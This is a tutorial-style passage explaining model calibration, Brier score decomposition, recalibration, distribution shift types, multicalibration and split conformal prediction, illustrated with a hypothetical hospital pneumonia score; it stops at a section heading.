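# Calibration under distribution shift and how deployed systems detect that their confidence is no longer valid

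## What a confidence value claims

Many AI systems attach a probability, called a confidence, to each answer they give. An image classifier computes one for every label it can assign, and a language model can write one out in words when a user asks for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead asked a language model the same question many times and used the share of replies that agreed in meaning. A doctor or a program that receives the answers can then act on the confident ones and check the rest.

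That division of labour works only if confidence matches how often the system is right, a property known as calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

About 80 of every 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. This requirement applies to groups of answers, so the outcome of a single answer can't show that its confidence value was wrong.

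The probability in the formula is taken over some population of cases, and the definition "depends crucially on the distribution", as Nakkiran and colleagues put it. If the population changes, a model can go from calibrated to miscalibrated even if its outputs stay the same.

### Measuring calibration

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to estimate the risk of pneumonia in every adult who arrives at the emergency department with a cough. The model takes in age, temperature, oxygen level and a blood test and outputs a probability of pneumonia. Its "answer" is always "pneumonia", so this probability is its confidence. Once the hospital knows which of 1,000 patients had the disease, a statistician groups them into bins by stated risk. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that everyone in a bin received the same probability.

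| Stated risk | Patients | Had pneumonia | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate (vertical axis) against the stated risk (horizontal axis). If the score were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here the first point does, but the other four fall further below it as the stated risk rises, so the score overestimates risk most for the patients it rates highest. Guo and colleagues note that such a diagram does not show how many cases each point represents. In this one, the point furthest from the diagonal represents 50 patients.

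Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the table into one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

ECE = 0.40 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.055.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of calibration, but it has no sign, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy. Across the 11 language models they tested, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

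Errors inside a bin can also cancel, which hides miscalibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) constructs a model whose outputs all lie very close to 0.5 and increase slightly with the input. Cases in the middle half of the input range are always positive and the others are always negative. With two bins, each bin holds as many positives as negatives, so the binned ECE is almost zero. Without bins, each output value corresponds to a single input whose outcome is certain, so the error is 0.5.

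They also prove that, when outputs vary continuously, no amount of data can certify a low unbinned ECE without assumptions about the data. For the binned version, they guarantee with 95% probability that the true value is at most the measured one plus √(2 ln 20 / n), where n is the number of cases. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, that margin is 0.077, larger than the measured value of 0.055.

### Calibration without information

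The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. It is calculated without bins, and lower is better. It is also "proper", which means a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by stating anything other than an honest best estimate.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. In a bin with stated risk p and observed rate q, the expected squared error is

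p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the scatter that would remain even if the stated risk were exactly right. Averaged over all bins, that scatter equals ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall rate, minus the variance of the bin rates around ȳ. Hence

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The names are slightly misleading. "Reliability" is the average squared gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' observed rates spread around the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the disease is. For the hospital, where 19% of patients had pneumonia, the sum is 0.0065 − 0.0299 + 0.1539 = 0.1305.

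If a forecaster replaces the model and tells every patient "19%", calibration is perfect and ECE is zero, because exactly 19% of the patients have pneumonia. But the forecast is useless for deciding whom to X-ray first. Its resolution is also zero, so its Brier score is just the uncertainty term, 0.1539, which is worse than the miscalibrated model's 0.1305. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) requires a useful forecast to have resolution greater than reliability.

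In practice, a developer who looks only at calibration error can move a model towards the base-rate forecaster without noticing. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a recalibration method that had scored very well on a form of ECE. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the method cut the miscalibration term by more than 90%, but it also more than doubled the Brier score and reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%.

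### Ranking, accuracy and calibration

Medical studies most often report a third kind of quality, how well the scores rank patients. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when the probabilities change but their order doesn't.

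The table compares the score as issued with three alternatives on the hospital's data. The first replaces each stated risk with the rate observed in its bin, the second replaces each stated risk with its square root (0.05 becomes 0.22, 0.90 becomes 0.95), and the third is the base-rate forecaster. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when the answer is "pneumonia" whenever the stated risk is above 0.5.

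| Forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as issued | 0.78 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 82% |
| Observed bin rates | 0.78 | 0 | 0.124 | 83% |
| Square roots | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.193 | 76% |
| 19% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.154 | 81% |

The first three rows rank patients identically, but the square-root version has a worse Brier score than a forecast with no information. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the base-rate forecaster reaches 81% by never diagnosing pneumonia.

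Better ranking does not guarantee better calibration in real risk scores either. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (AUROC 0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated their risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

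Calibration does not determine an individual's risk either, because many different forecasts can be calibrated on the same population. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro et al., 2026) fitted five types of model to the same six facts about 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. For one patient, the five predicted risks were 0.00, 0.011, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.10, which fall on both sides of the study's 0.02 threshold. Part of this disagreement arose because two of the models were visibly miscalibrated. But logistic regression and the neural network were both well calibrated, and at that threshold logistic regression caught 98% of the clots while the neural network caught 82%. These figures come from the patients used to build the models, so they probably overstate the performance of all five.

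### The standard repair

Recalibration uses held-out labelled data, known as the calibration set, to adjust a trained model's confidences. The most common method for neural networks is temperature scaling. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. Engineers pick the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in the calibration set.

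The order of the labels never changes, so the model's top answer and accuracy stay the same. With this small adjustment, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on one 110-layer image network.

Temperature scaling does not fix every calibration error. With two labels and T = 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.05 becomes 0.19. The hospital's score is too high almost everywhere but correct for the lowest risks, so a single temperature would improve the high risks and make the low ones less accurate. Platt scaling, the older method from which temperature scaling derives, has a second constant that can shift all the log-odds up or down.

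Both methods set their constants using one calibration set, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. T reflects how overconfident the network was on the calibration set, and it does not change when a different kind of patient arrives.

### Coverage

Some systems output a prediction set instead of a single answer with a probability: a list of labels, or an interval of values, meant to contain the truth at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the usual promise, marginal coverage, as

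P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the miss rate the user will tolerate. Conformal prediction, which sizes the sets by the model's errors on a calibration set, is the main way to achieve it.

Suppose the hospital's software now chooses among several diagnoses. For one patient it outputs "pneumonia, 0.6" and the set {pneumonia, bronchitis} with 90% coverage. If the software is calibrated, 60% of the patients whose top diagnosis has a confidence of 0.6 have that diagnosis. The 90% coverage is an average over all patients, whatever the software's confidence. The sets would reach it if they contained the correct diagnosis for all of 800 easy patients and only half of 200 hard ones, and this patient may be one of the 200.

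Prediction sets can achieve their target coverage without being informative, just as a forecaster can be calibrated by always predicting the base rate. For example, software that lists every possible diagnosis for a random 90% of patients and no diagnoses for the rest has 90% coverage but no medical value.

Calibration also guarantees coverage if the probabilities of all diagnoses are jointly calibrated, not just that of the top one. In that case, adding diagnoses to the set until their probabilities sum to at least 0.9 yields at least 90% coverage. Like calibration, though, coverage is defined for a particular population.

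### How the population can change

X is the model's input about a patient, Y is the label (pneumonia or not), P is the distribution before a change, and Q is the distribution after it. Researchers classify shifts by what stays fixed. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the standard definitions of the first two types below.

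Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X) ≠ Q(X), while the chance of each label given the input stays the same, P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). Suppose two nursing homes open near the hospital and the share of patients over 80 rises from 10% to 30%. An 85-year-old with a given temperature and oxygen level is as likely to have pneumonia as before. The shift can also affect ranking, because AUROC depends on the mix of patients, as *Model-Based ROC Curve* points out.

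In label shift, by contrast, the frequencies of the labels change, P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but patients with and without pneumonia each look the same as before, P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 19% to 38%, Bayes' rule turns a true risk of 30% into 53% for a patient with the same findings. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and then flags 5% of them one January. They suspect that the real rate is even higher, because the model still uses the old base rate in every uncertain case.

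In concept shift, the probability of the label given the input, P(Y|X), changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the pure case, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, the hospital might start requiring a CT scan before anyone records "pneumonia", so the same patients would arrive with the same findings but fewer would receive the label. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as in the epidemic example, but only through the base rate, so the same correction to the odds fixes every patient's risk estimate. In general, no single correction does this for concept shift.

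The density ratio, q(x)/p(x), measures how much more common an input is after the shift than before it. If only the age mix has changed at the hospital, the ratio is 0.30/0.10 = 3 for patients over 80 and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 for everyone else. Real inputs have many features, so the ratio has to be estimated. One method that Moreo describes is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input probability r of being new, the estimated ratio is r/(1 − r), so a probability of 0.75 gives a ratio of 3.

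All of this assumes that the old data contained patients like the new ones. If the emergency department begins to admit children, the score receives inputs outside the range on which anyone built or checked it, and the denominator of the density ratio is zero. The kind of shift is also unclear, because the old data define no probability of pneumonia given a child's findings to compare with the new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of concept shift are no longer well defined once the old and new input ranges differ. The old records contain no labels for children, so any risk the score assigns to a child is an extrapolation.

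## Calibration when the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a statistician has recalibrated the hospital's pneumonia score, so that 70% of the patients with a stated risk of 0.7 have pneumonia. Then the mix of patients changes, but a patient with given findings is as likely to have pneumonia as before. This is called covariate shift, and it often makes the recalibrated risks invalid.

### Two groups behind one number

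Say the patients at 0.7 come from two equally large groups. Of those over 80, 90% have pneumonia, and of the younger ones 50% do. The score gives everyone 0.7, which is right on average. Then a university opens nearby, and only 20% of the patients at this risk level are over 80. The share with pneumonia becomes

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

Nobody has touched the software and no individual's risk has changed, but 0.7 is now 12 percentage points too high.

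The general formula takes three lines. Let η(x) be the true rate for input x, f(x) the confidence and w(x) the density ratio. An average over the new data equals an average over the old data in which each case has weight w. Among new cases with confidence p, the true rate is therefore

E[w η | f = p] / E[w | f = p],

where both averages run over the old data. If the score was calibrated there, E[η | f = p] = p. Subtracting p from the new rate gives

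new rate − p = Cov(w, η | f = p) / E[w | f = p].

The covariance is positive if the cases that became more common have higher true rates than other cases with the same confidence, and negative if they have lower rates. In the example, if the same number of patients receive 0.7 as before, w is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the over-80s and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the rest, so the average weight is 1 and the covariance is −0.12, which is the gap.

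Any mix of these two groups has a true rate between 0.5 and 0.9. The possible calibration error therefore depends on how much true rates vary among cases with the same confidence, which ECE on the old data does not measure. The base-rate forecaster is the extreme case because it gives every patient the same probability. If a new mix of patients raises the overall rate from 19% to 30%, its forecast is 11 points too low for the hospital as a whole.

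The formula also shows two cases in which calibration still holds after the shift. In the first, f equals η on the new inputs, so patients with the same stated risk have the same true risk. This is a much stronger condition than calibration. In the second, the shift is unrelated to η within each confidence level. For example, if twice as many patients arrive with a stated risk of 0.9, but the mix of patients at 0.9 stays the same, then 0.9 is still correct.

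A statistician can estimate the gap without any new labels. The average outcome at input x is η(x), so the old outcomes can stand in for η, and unlabelled new inputs are enough to estimate w. Recalibrating on the old cases with weights w removes the gap, and a later section uses the same weights to repair prediction sets. The weighting adds noise, because an old patient with a weight of 50 counts as 50 patients but supplies only one outcome.

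The method also needs old patients who resemble the new ones, so it can't help with children. And the software must record whatever the shift changes. If it doesn't record age, the arrival of the students changes the rate of pneumonia among patients with identical recorded inputs. For this software, that is concept shift, and weights based on the recorded inputs won't correct for it.

### When the base rate changes

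Label shift has a simpler repair. Since patients with and without the disease each look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Suppose developers built a score on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and it outputs 0.8 for a patient at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The base-rate odds were 1 to 1 in the development data but are 1 to 9 at the clinic, so the patient's odds should be divided by 9. That gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. A doctor who reads the 0.8 as the patient's risk overstates it by a factor of 2.6.

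This correction doesn't require f to equal η, only that f was calibrated on the old data. If the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so does the distribution of any score computed from them, which makes the correction exact at every confidence level. With more than two labels, the correction multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. This requires the probabilities of all labels to be jointly calibrated on the old data, and every label in the new data to have occurred in the old.

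The hospital also needs to know the new base rate, often before any diagnoses are final. Under label shift, the score's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay fixed, so the hospital can estimate the base rate from the share of patients who score above 0.5. As first issued, the score put 42% of patients with pneumonia and 8.6% of the others above 0.5, or 15% of all patients. If an epidemic raises that 15% to 21.4%, solving 0.42p + 0.086(1 − p) = 0.214 gives a new base rate p of about 38%. The label-shift estimator of Lipton, Wang and Smola applies the same method to many labels.

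The label-shift correction fails if the shift is of a different kind. Suppose the rate of pneumonia doubles from 19% to 38% because more elderly patients arrive, and the score already equals each patient's true risk. A stated risk of 30% is then still correct, but the correction would raise it to 53%. That would be the right figure if an epidemic had caused the increase. The base rate is the same in both cases, so the operator needs some idea of why it rose.

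### Image classifiers: from artificial damage to real shifts

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made this problem widely known with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000, then added 16 kinds of distortion to the test images, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also trained a model on 37 million online advertisements to predict clicks, and simulated drift by replacing category values with random ones.

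The table gives the ECE of four methods across the shifted test sets. Temperature scaling was fitted on undamaged data. Dropout makes many predictions, each with random parts of the network switched off, and averages them. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
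|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on images, but the improvement disappeared as the damage grew. On the advertisements, it made calibration worse. Ensembles did best on badly damaged images, but their ECE on the advertisements was no better than a single network's.

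A heavily blurred photograph has almost no counterpart in the old data, so a density ratio has little to reweight. An ensemble instead averages the predictions of several networks. Networks that agree on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones, and averaging then lowers the confidence. If two networks give "cat" 0.9 and a third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. Ovadia and colleagues found that single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift, so extra computing power does not explain the improvement. Most of the gain came from the first five networks, but running five takes five times as much computation as running one.

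Synthetic shifts such as blur and random tokens are convenient for testing, but results on them don't always hold for the natural shifts that occur in deployment. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. Their test images included chest X-rays from another hospital, mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new locations.

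For single models, the most effective recalibration under shift was ordinary temperature scaling with photographs of textures added to the calibration set. The textures were unrelated to any of the tasks, and there was about one for every ten ordinary images. The target for each texture was equal probability for every class, so 20% each in a five-class task. This did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift, and when the calibration set included textures, the choice of recalibration method made no significant difference.

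On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to go with worse calibration on familiar images. For temperature scaling, the likely reason is that a single temperature applies to every prediction, so raising it to flatten the predictions for textures flattens all the others too. That offsets overconfidence on shifted images but makes the model underconfident on ordinary ones. A hospital whose scanner rarely changes would have worse calibration on its everyday images and would seldom see the shifted images where the method helps.

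Changing the training had a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, with a penalty for very confident outputs. Without recalibration, models trained from scratch this way had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of those seven, their ECE was about half that of models with standard training. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than standard training.

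Foundation models gave a more general improvement. These are networks that developers first train on very large and varied image collections and then fine-tune for a task. They were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whatever the recalibration method. Size doesn't explain it, because the same architecture was worse calibrated without the pretraining. In terms of the formula, broad pretraining plausibly brings f closer to η on the new images, and these models were more accurate too. They still gained from recalibration. (A language model's stated confidence on an unfamiliar task is a separate problem, which comes later.)

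Ensembles of only three models also improved calibration under shift with every strategy. Scaling each member before averaging worked better than scaling the average on shifted images, but worse on familiar ones. This makes sense because a temperature fitted to the average on familiar data can reverse some of the drop in confidence that averaging causes. Texture photographs often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence enough. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each scaled before averaging.

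### Drift in a drug company's records

In practice, a shift usually combines more than one type. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data*, studied the records of 15 laboratory tests at a pharmaceutical company, each covering about 5,000 to 92,000 compounds. The models predicted whether a compound had a desirable property, such as blocking a particular protein. The researchers sorted each test's records by date into five equal parts, trained the models on the earliest records, recalibrated them on the next part and tested them on the part after that.

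Seven of the tests belonged to projects aimed at a single protein. Chemists on such projects work through one family of molecules after another, and both the molecules and the share of desirable ones changed considerably. The other eight tests measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity for many projects, and their data drifted less.

When three parts of the data were used for training, recalibration improved an ensemble of 25 networks in only 8 of the 15 tests, even though the calibration data came from the period just before the test data. The benefit shrank as the chemical distance between calibration and test compounds grew. In five of the seven project tests, a single network was as well calibrated as the ensemble. In seven of the eight general tests, the best-calibrated model was either the ensemble or a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights.

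Friesacher and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because the share of desirable compounds changed. All 25 networks learn the same outdated base rate, so their predictions can agree and still all be wrong in the same direction. The prior-odds correction might not have helped either, since new families of molecules probably also changed what a desirable compound looks like.

A method's past calibration was also a poor guide to its later calibration. The researchers repeated the comparison at three points in each test's history, and the same method was among the best calibrated every time in only 4 of the 15 tests. They recommend re-evaluating the models whenever newer data arrive.

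### Calibration on many groups at once

If the trouble comes from different groups sharing one confidence value, a developer can look for such groups in advance. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated on every group in a list, where the groups may overlap. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition as

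E[h(X) (Y − p) | f = p] = 0, for every h in the list and every confidence p.

For an ordinary group, h(x) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The hospital's score fails the condition for the over-80s. They make up half the patients who score 0.7, and their true rate is 0.2 higher than that score, so the left side of the condition is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. To meet the condition, the score has to assign different risks to the over-80s and the other patients.

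Any function can serve as h, including a density ratio w. Putting w in place of h gives E[w η | f = p] = p × E[w | f = p], so the covariance is zero and the true rate after the shift is exactly p. The developer doesn't need to know which shift will happen, as long as its density ratio is on the list. A score that meets the condition for two functions also meets it for any weighted sum of them, so a list of age bands covers every shift that changes only the proportions of those bands.

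Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used a weaker condition that does not apply to each confidence level separately. It guarantees that the average prediction in a new population is close to the average outcome, with an error that depends on how well the listed functions fit the shift. This is useful for estimating a country's death rate, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. If a model predicts 0.6 for one half of the population and 0.4 for the other, its average is correct even if the true rates are reversed.

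One test of calibration under a changed mix of inputs used two American health surveys with different mixes of people. Within 15 years, 27.7% of the adults in the first survey and 17.6% of those in the second had died, so using the first rate to estimate the second gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. A prediction model trained on the first survey reduced that error to 1.1 points. The error fell to 0.5 points after an algorithm repeatedly searched for groups with biased predictions and corrected them, using no data from the second survey. This correction reduced the model's error in 11 of 12 subgroups, for example from 6.0 to 1.8 points among people aged 18 to 24. The exception was people over 75, for whom the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

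Both results depend on which groups are listed. *HappyMap* (2023) guarantees a good estimate on a new population only if that population's density ratio belongs to the chosen class, and the ratio can't be estimated without samples from that population.

Suppose the statistician has audited the score by age and sex, and among patients who score 0.7, the true rate of pneumonia is 0.7 in every age band and for both sexes. Half of these patients take drugs that suppress the immune system. Pneumonia is present in 90% of those who take the drugs and 50% of those who don't. If a transplant clinic moves away and the share of patients on these drugs falls to 20%, the true rate drops to 0.58, just as it did before the audit.

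Protection can be partial. If the density ratio w is a listed function plus a remainder r, only the remainder contributes to the calibration gap, which is E[r (Y − p) | f = p] / E[w | f = p]. For example, the age bands partly protect older transplant patients. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) similarly measures the distance from the true density ratio to the nearest function in the class. An operator can't compute that distance before the shift happens.

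Kim and colleagues deliberately produced a failure of this kind. They took survey data on whether people had voted and exaggerated the difference between two samples, using either a decision tree or a logistic formula to define the shift. A predictor audited with decision trees had low errors under the tree-based shift but considerable errors under the logistic ones. A predictor audited with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, had low errors overall.

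A longer list of groups helps, but it requires more data. Only 50 of the hospital's 1,000 patients had a stated risk of 0.90. A group that makes up a tenth of those 50 has five patients, too few to distinguish a true rate of 0.9 from one of 0.7.

To cover concept shift, Wu and colleagues extend the list to functions of the input and the label together. If the list contains the right ratio for a shift, the score stays calibrated under that shift too. The true rate η always passes when the list contains only functions of the input, however long it is, but with joint functions there may be no useful score that passes. Adding the function h(x, y) = y, for instance, would require the score to predict every outcome perfectly. A developer therefore has to choose which changes in the relation between inputs and labels to guard against.

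### Calibration in several places at once

A list of groups can include only those someone thought of. An alternative is to collect data from several hospitals and compare the classifier's calibration across them. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier that assigns patients a 0.9 risk of illness when the true rate is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. The classifier looks calibrated if the data are pooled with equal numbers of these patients from each hospital. The difference between the hospitals suggests that it relies on something whose link to illness varies between them, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays.

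They therefore require calibration in each training hospital separately. This also guarantees calibration in any new hospital whose patient distribution is a linear combination of the old ones, even if its mix lies outside the range seen in training. In the earlier example, both age groups receive a risk of 0.7. If their proportions are 60/40 in one hospital and 40/60 in another, the true rates are 0.74 and 0.66. A score calibrated in both hospitals must give the two groups different risks, and it will then also be calibrated at 20/80.

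Wald and colleagues assume a model of the data in which the label has two values, the features follow normal distributions within each label, and some features are unstable, meaning they relate to the label differently in each hospital. They prove that a linear classifier must ignore the unstable features if it is calibrated in more than twice as many hospitals as there are unstable features. With ten unstable features, that requires at least 21 hospitals. Such a classifier stays calibrated in every hospital that fits the model. They also assume that the hospitals differ in sufficiently varied ways and that each provides unlimited data.

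In their experiments, they trained neural networks, to which the theorem does not apply, with a penalty that adds up the calibration errors of the separate domains. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. These gains are large, but accuracy is only indirect evidence that the confidences stay calibrated in a new place. The researchers treat the theory as motivation for the practical method rather than a full justification.

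The unlisted group can cause miscalibration here too, unless its share of patients happens to differ among the training hospitals. If half the patients who score 0.7 take immune-suppressing drugs in every training hospital, the score can be calibrated in all of them and still be 12 percentage points too high in a new hospital where only a fifth of those patients take the drugs.

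## Exchangeability and the conformal guarantee

The methods so far try to correct a model's probabilities. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses them to build prediction sets. These sets reach the coverage the user asks for, even if the model is poor. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases in a precise sense, called exchangeability, which a distribution shift can break.

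### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses one part of the labelled data to train the model and keeps the rest as the calibration set. It needs a nonconformity score, a number measuring how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the model's probability for that answer. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a patient's length of stay, the score can be the absolute error.

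Suppose the hospital's software chooses among several diagnoses, the calibration set has n = 99 patients, and the target coverage is 90%, so α = 0.1. The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the score of the correct diagnosis for each of the 99 patients. If the software gave a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say the 90th smallest score is 0.80.
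4. For each new patient, output every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

If a new patient's probabilities are 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.25 for bronchitis, 0.10 for asthma and 0.05 for heart failure, the prediction set is {pneumonia, bronchitis}. For length of stay, a threshold of three days would give the predicted stay plus or minus three days.

### Why the sets reach 90%

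The set contains the correct diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis has a score no higher than the threshold. Nobody knows this score yet, but the proof only needs its rank. Add it to the 99 calibration scores and suppose that no two of the 100 are equal. If the new patient is no different in kind from the other 99, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100. In general,

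P(true answer is in the set) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding k up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only increase it further.

The proof also shows why the formula uses n + 1. Using the 89th of the 99 scores, roughly their 90th percentile, would give only 89% coverage. The correction has a large effect when there are very few patients. With nine patients, the threshold is the largest score. With eight, it would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every diagnosis.

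The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model leads to large prediction sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that even scores that are pure noise give valid sets, though each set is then a random collection of labels, large enough to reach the target coverage.

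The calibration patients have to be separate from the training patients. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so scores from training patients would be too low and so would the threshold. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both training and calibration. It adds the new patient to the training data with a provisional diagnosis, retrains the model, and repeats this for every possible diagnosis. Retraining a large neural network that many times usually takes far too much computation.

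### Conformal p-values

The same calculation can test one diagnosis at a time. The conformal p-value of a candidate answer y is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of y) / (n + 1).

The p-value of a diagnosis y measures how unusual the new patient would be among the calibration patients if y were correct. Pneumonia has a score of 0.40 for the patient above. If 29 of the 99 calibration scores are at least that high, its p-value is 30/100 = 0.30. If 12 scores are at least bronchitis's 0.75 and four are at least asthma's 0.90, the p-values for those diagnoses are 0.13 and 0.05. Keeping every diagnosis with a p-value above α = 0.1 gives {pneumonia, bronchitis} again. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the two procedures always produce the same set.

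A p-value of 0.30 for pneumonia means that about 30% of correct diagnoses fit the software's predictions this badly or worse. It is not the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Several diagnoses can have high p-values at once. If all of them have low p-values, the prediction set is empty.

For the correct diagnosis, the p-value is at most 0.1 in no more than 10% of cases, at most 0.05 in no more than 5%, and so on. If small p-values for the correct diagnosis become more common than that, something has changed. A later section describes alarms based on this fact.

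### Easy patients and hard patients

Because the 90% is an average over patients, coverage can differ greatly between groups. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always contain the true answer for group A, which makes up 90% of the population, and never for group B, the other 10%.

This is unfair to group B even if nothing changes, and it also makes coverage vulnerable to a change in the mix of patients. If B's share grows from 10% to 30%, coverage falls to 70%. The formula resembles the one for calibration. Let c(x) be the coverage among patients with input x and w(x) the density ratio. If only the mix of inputs changes,

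new coverage − old coverage = Cov(w, c).

In the example the covariance is −0.20. It would be zero if coverage were 90% in both groups, whatever happened to their sizes.

Ideally, a hospital would have at least 90% coverage for every possible input, which is called conditional coverage. No method can guarantee this in general while keeping the prediction sets small enough to be useful. The calibration set may include no one with a patient's exact combination of age, temperature and blood results, in which case it contains no direct evidence about coverage for such patients.

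A more modest solution is to compute a separate threshold for each group on a list, such as age bands. Coverage is then at least 90% in every listed group, and this still holds if only the groups' proportions change. As with multicalibration, someone has to choose the right groups, and each one needs enough data. An age band with eight calibration patients would get sets that contain every diagnosis.

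Angelopoulos and Bates note that scoring each label by one minus its predicted probability gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative that adds labels from most to least likely until their total probability passes a calibrated threshold. To check how uneven coverage is, they suggest measuring it for each group and each set size, and reporting the lowest figure.

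### The luck of one calibration set

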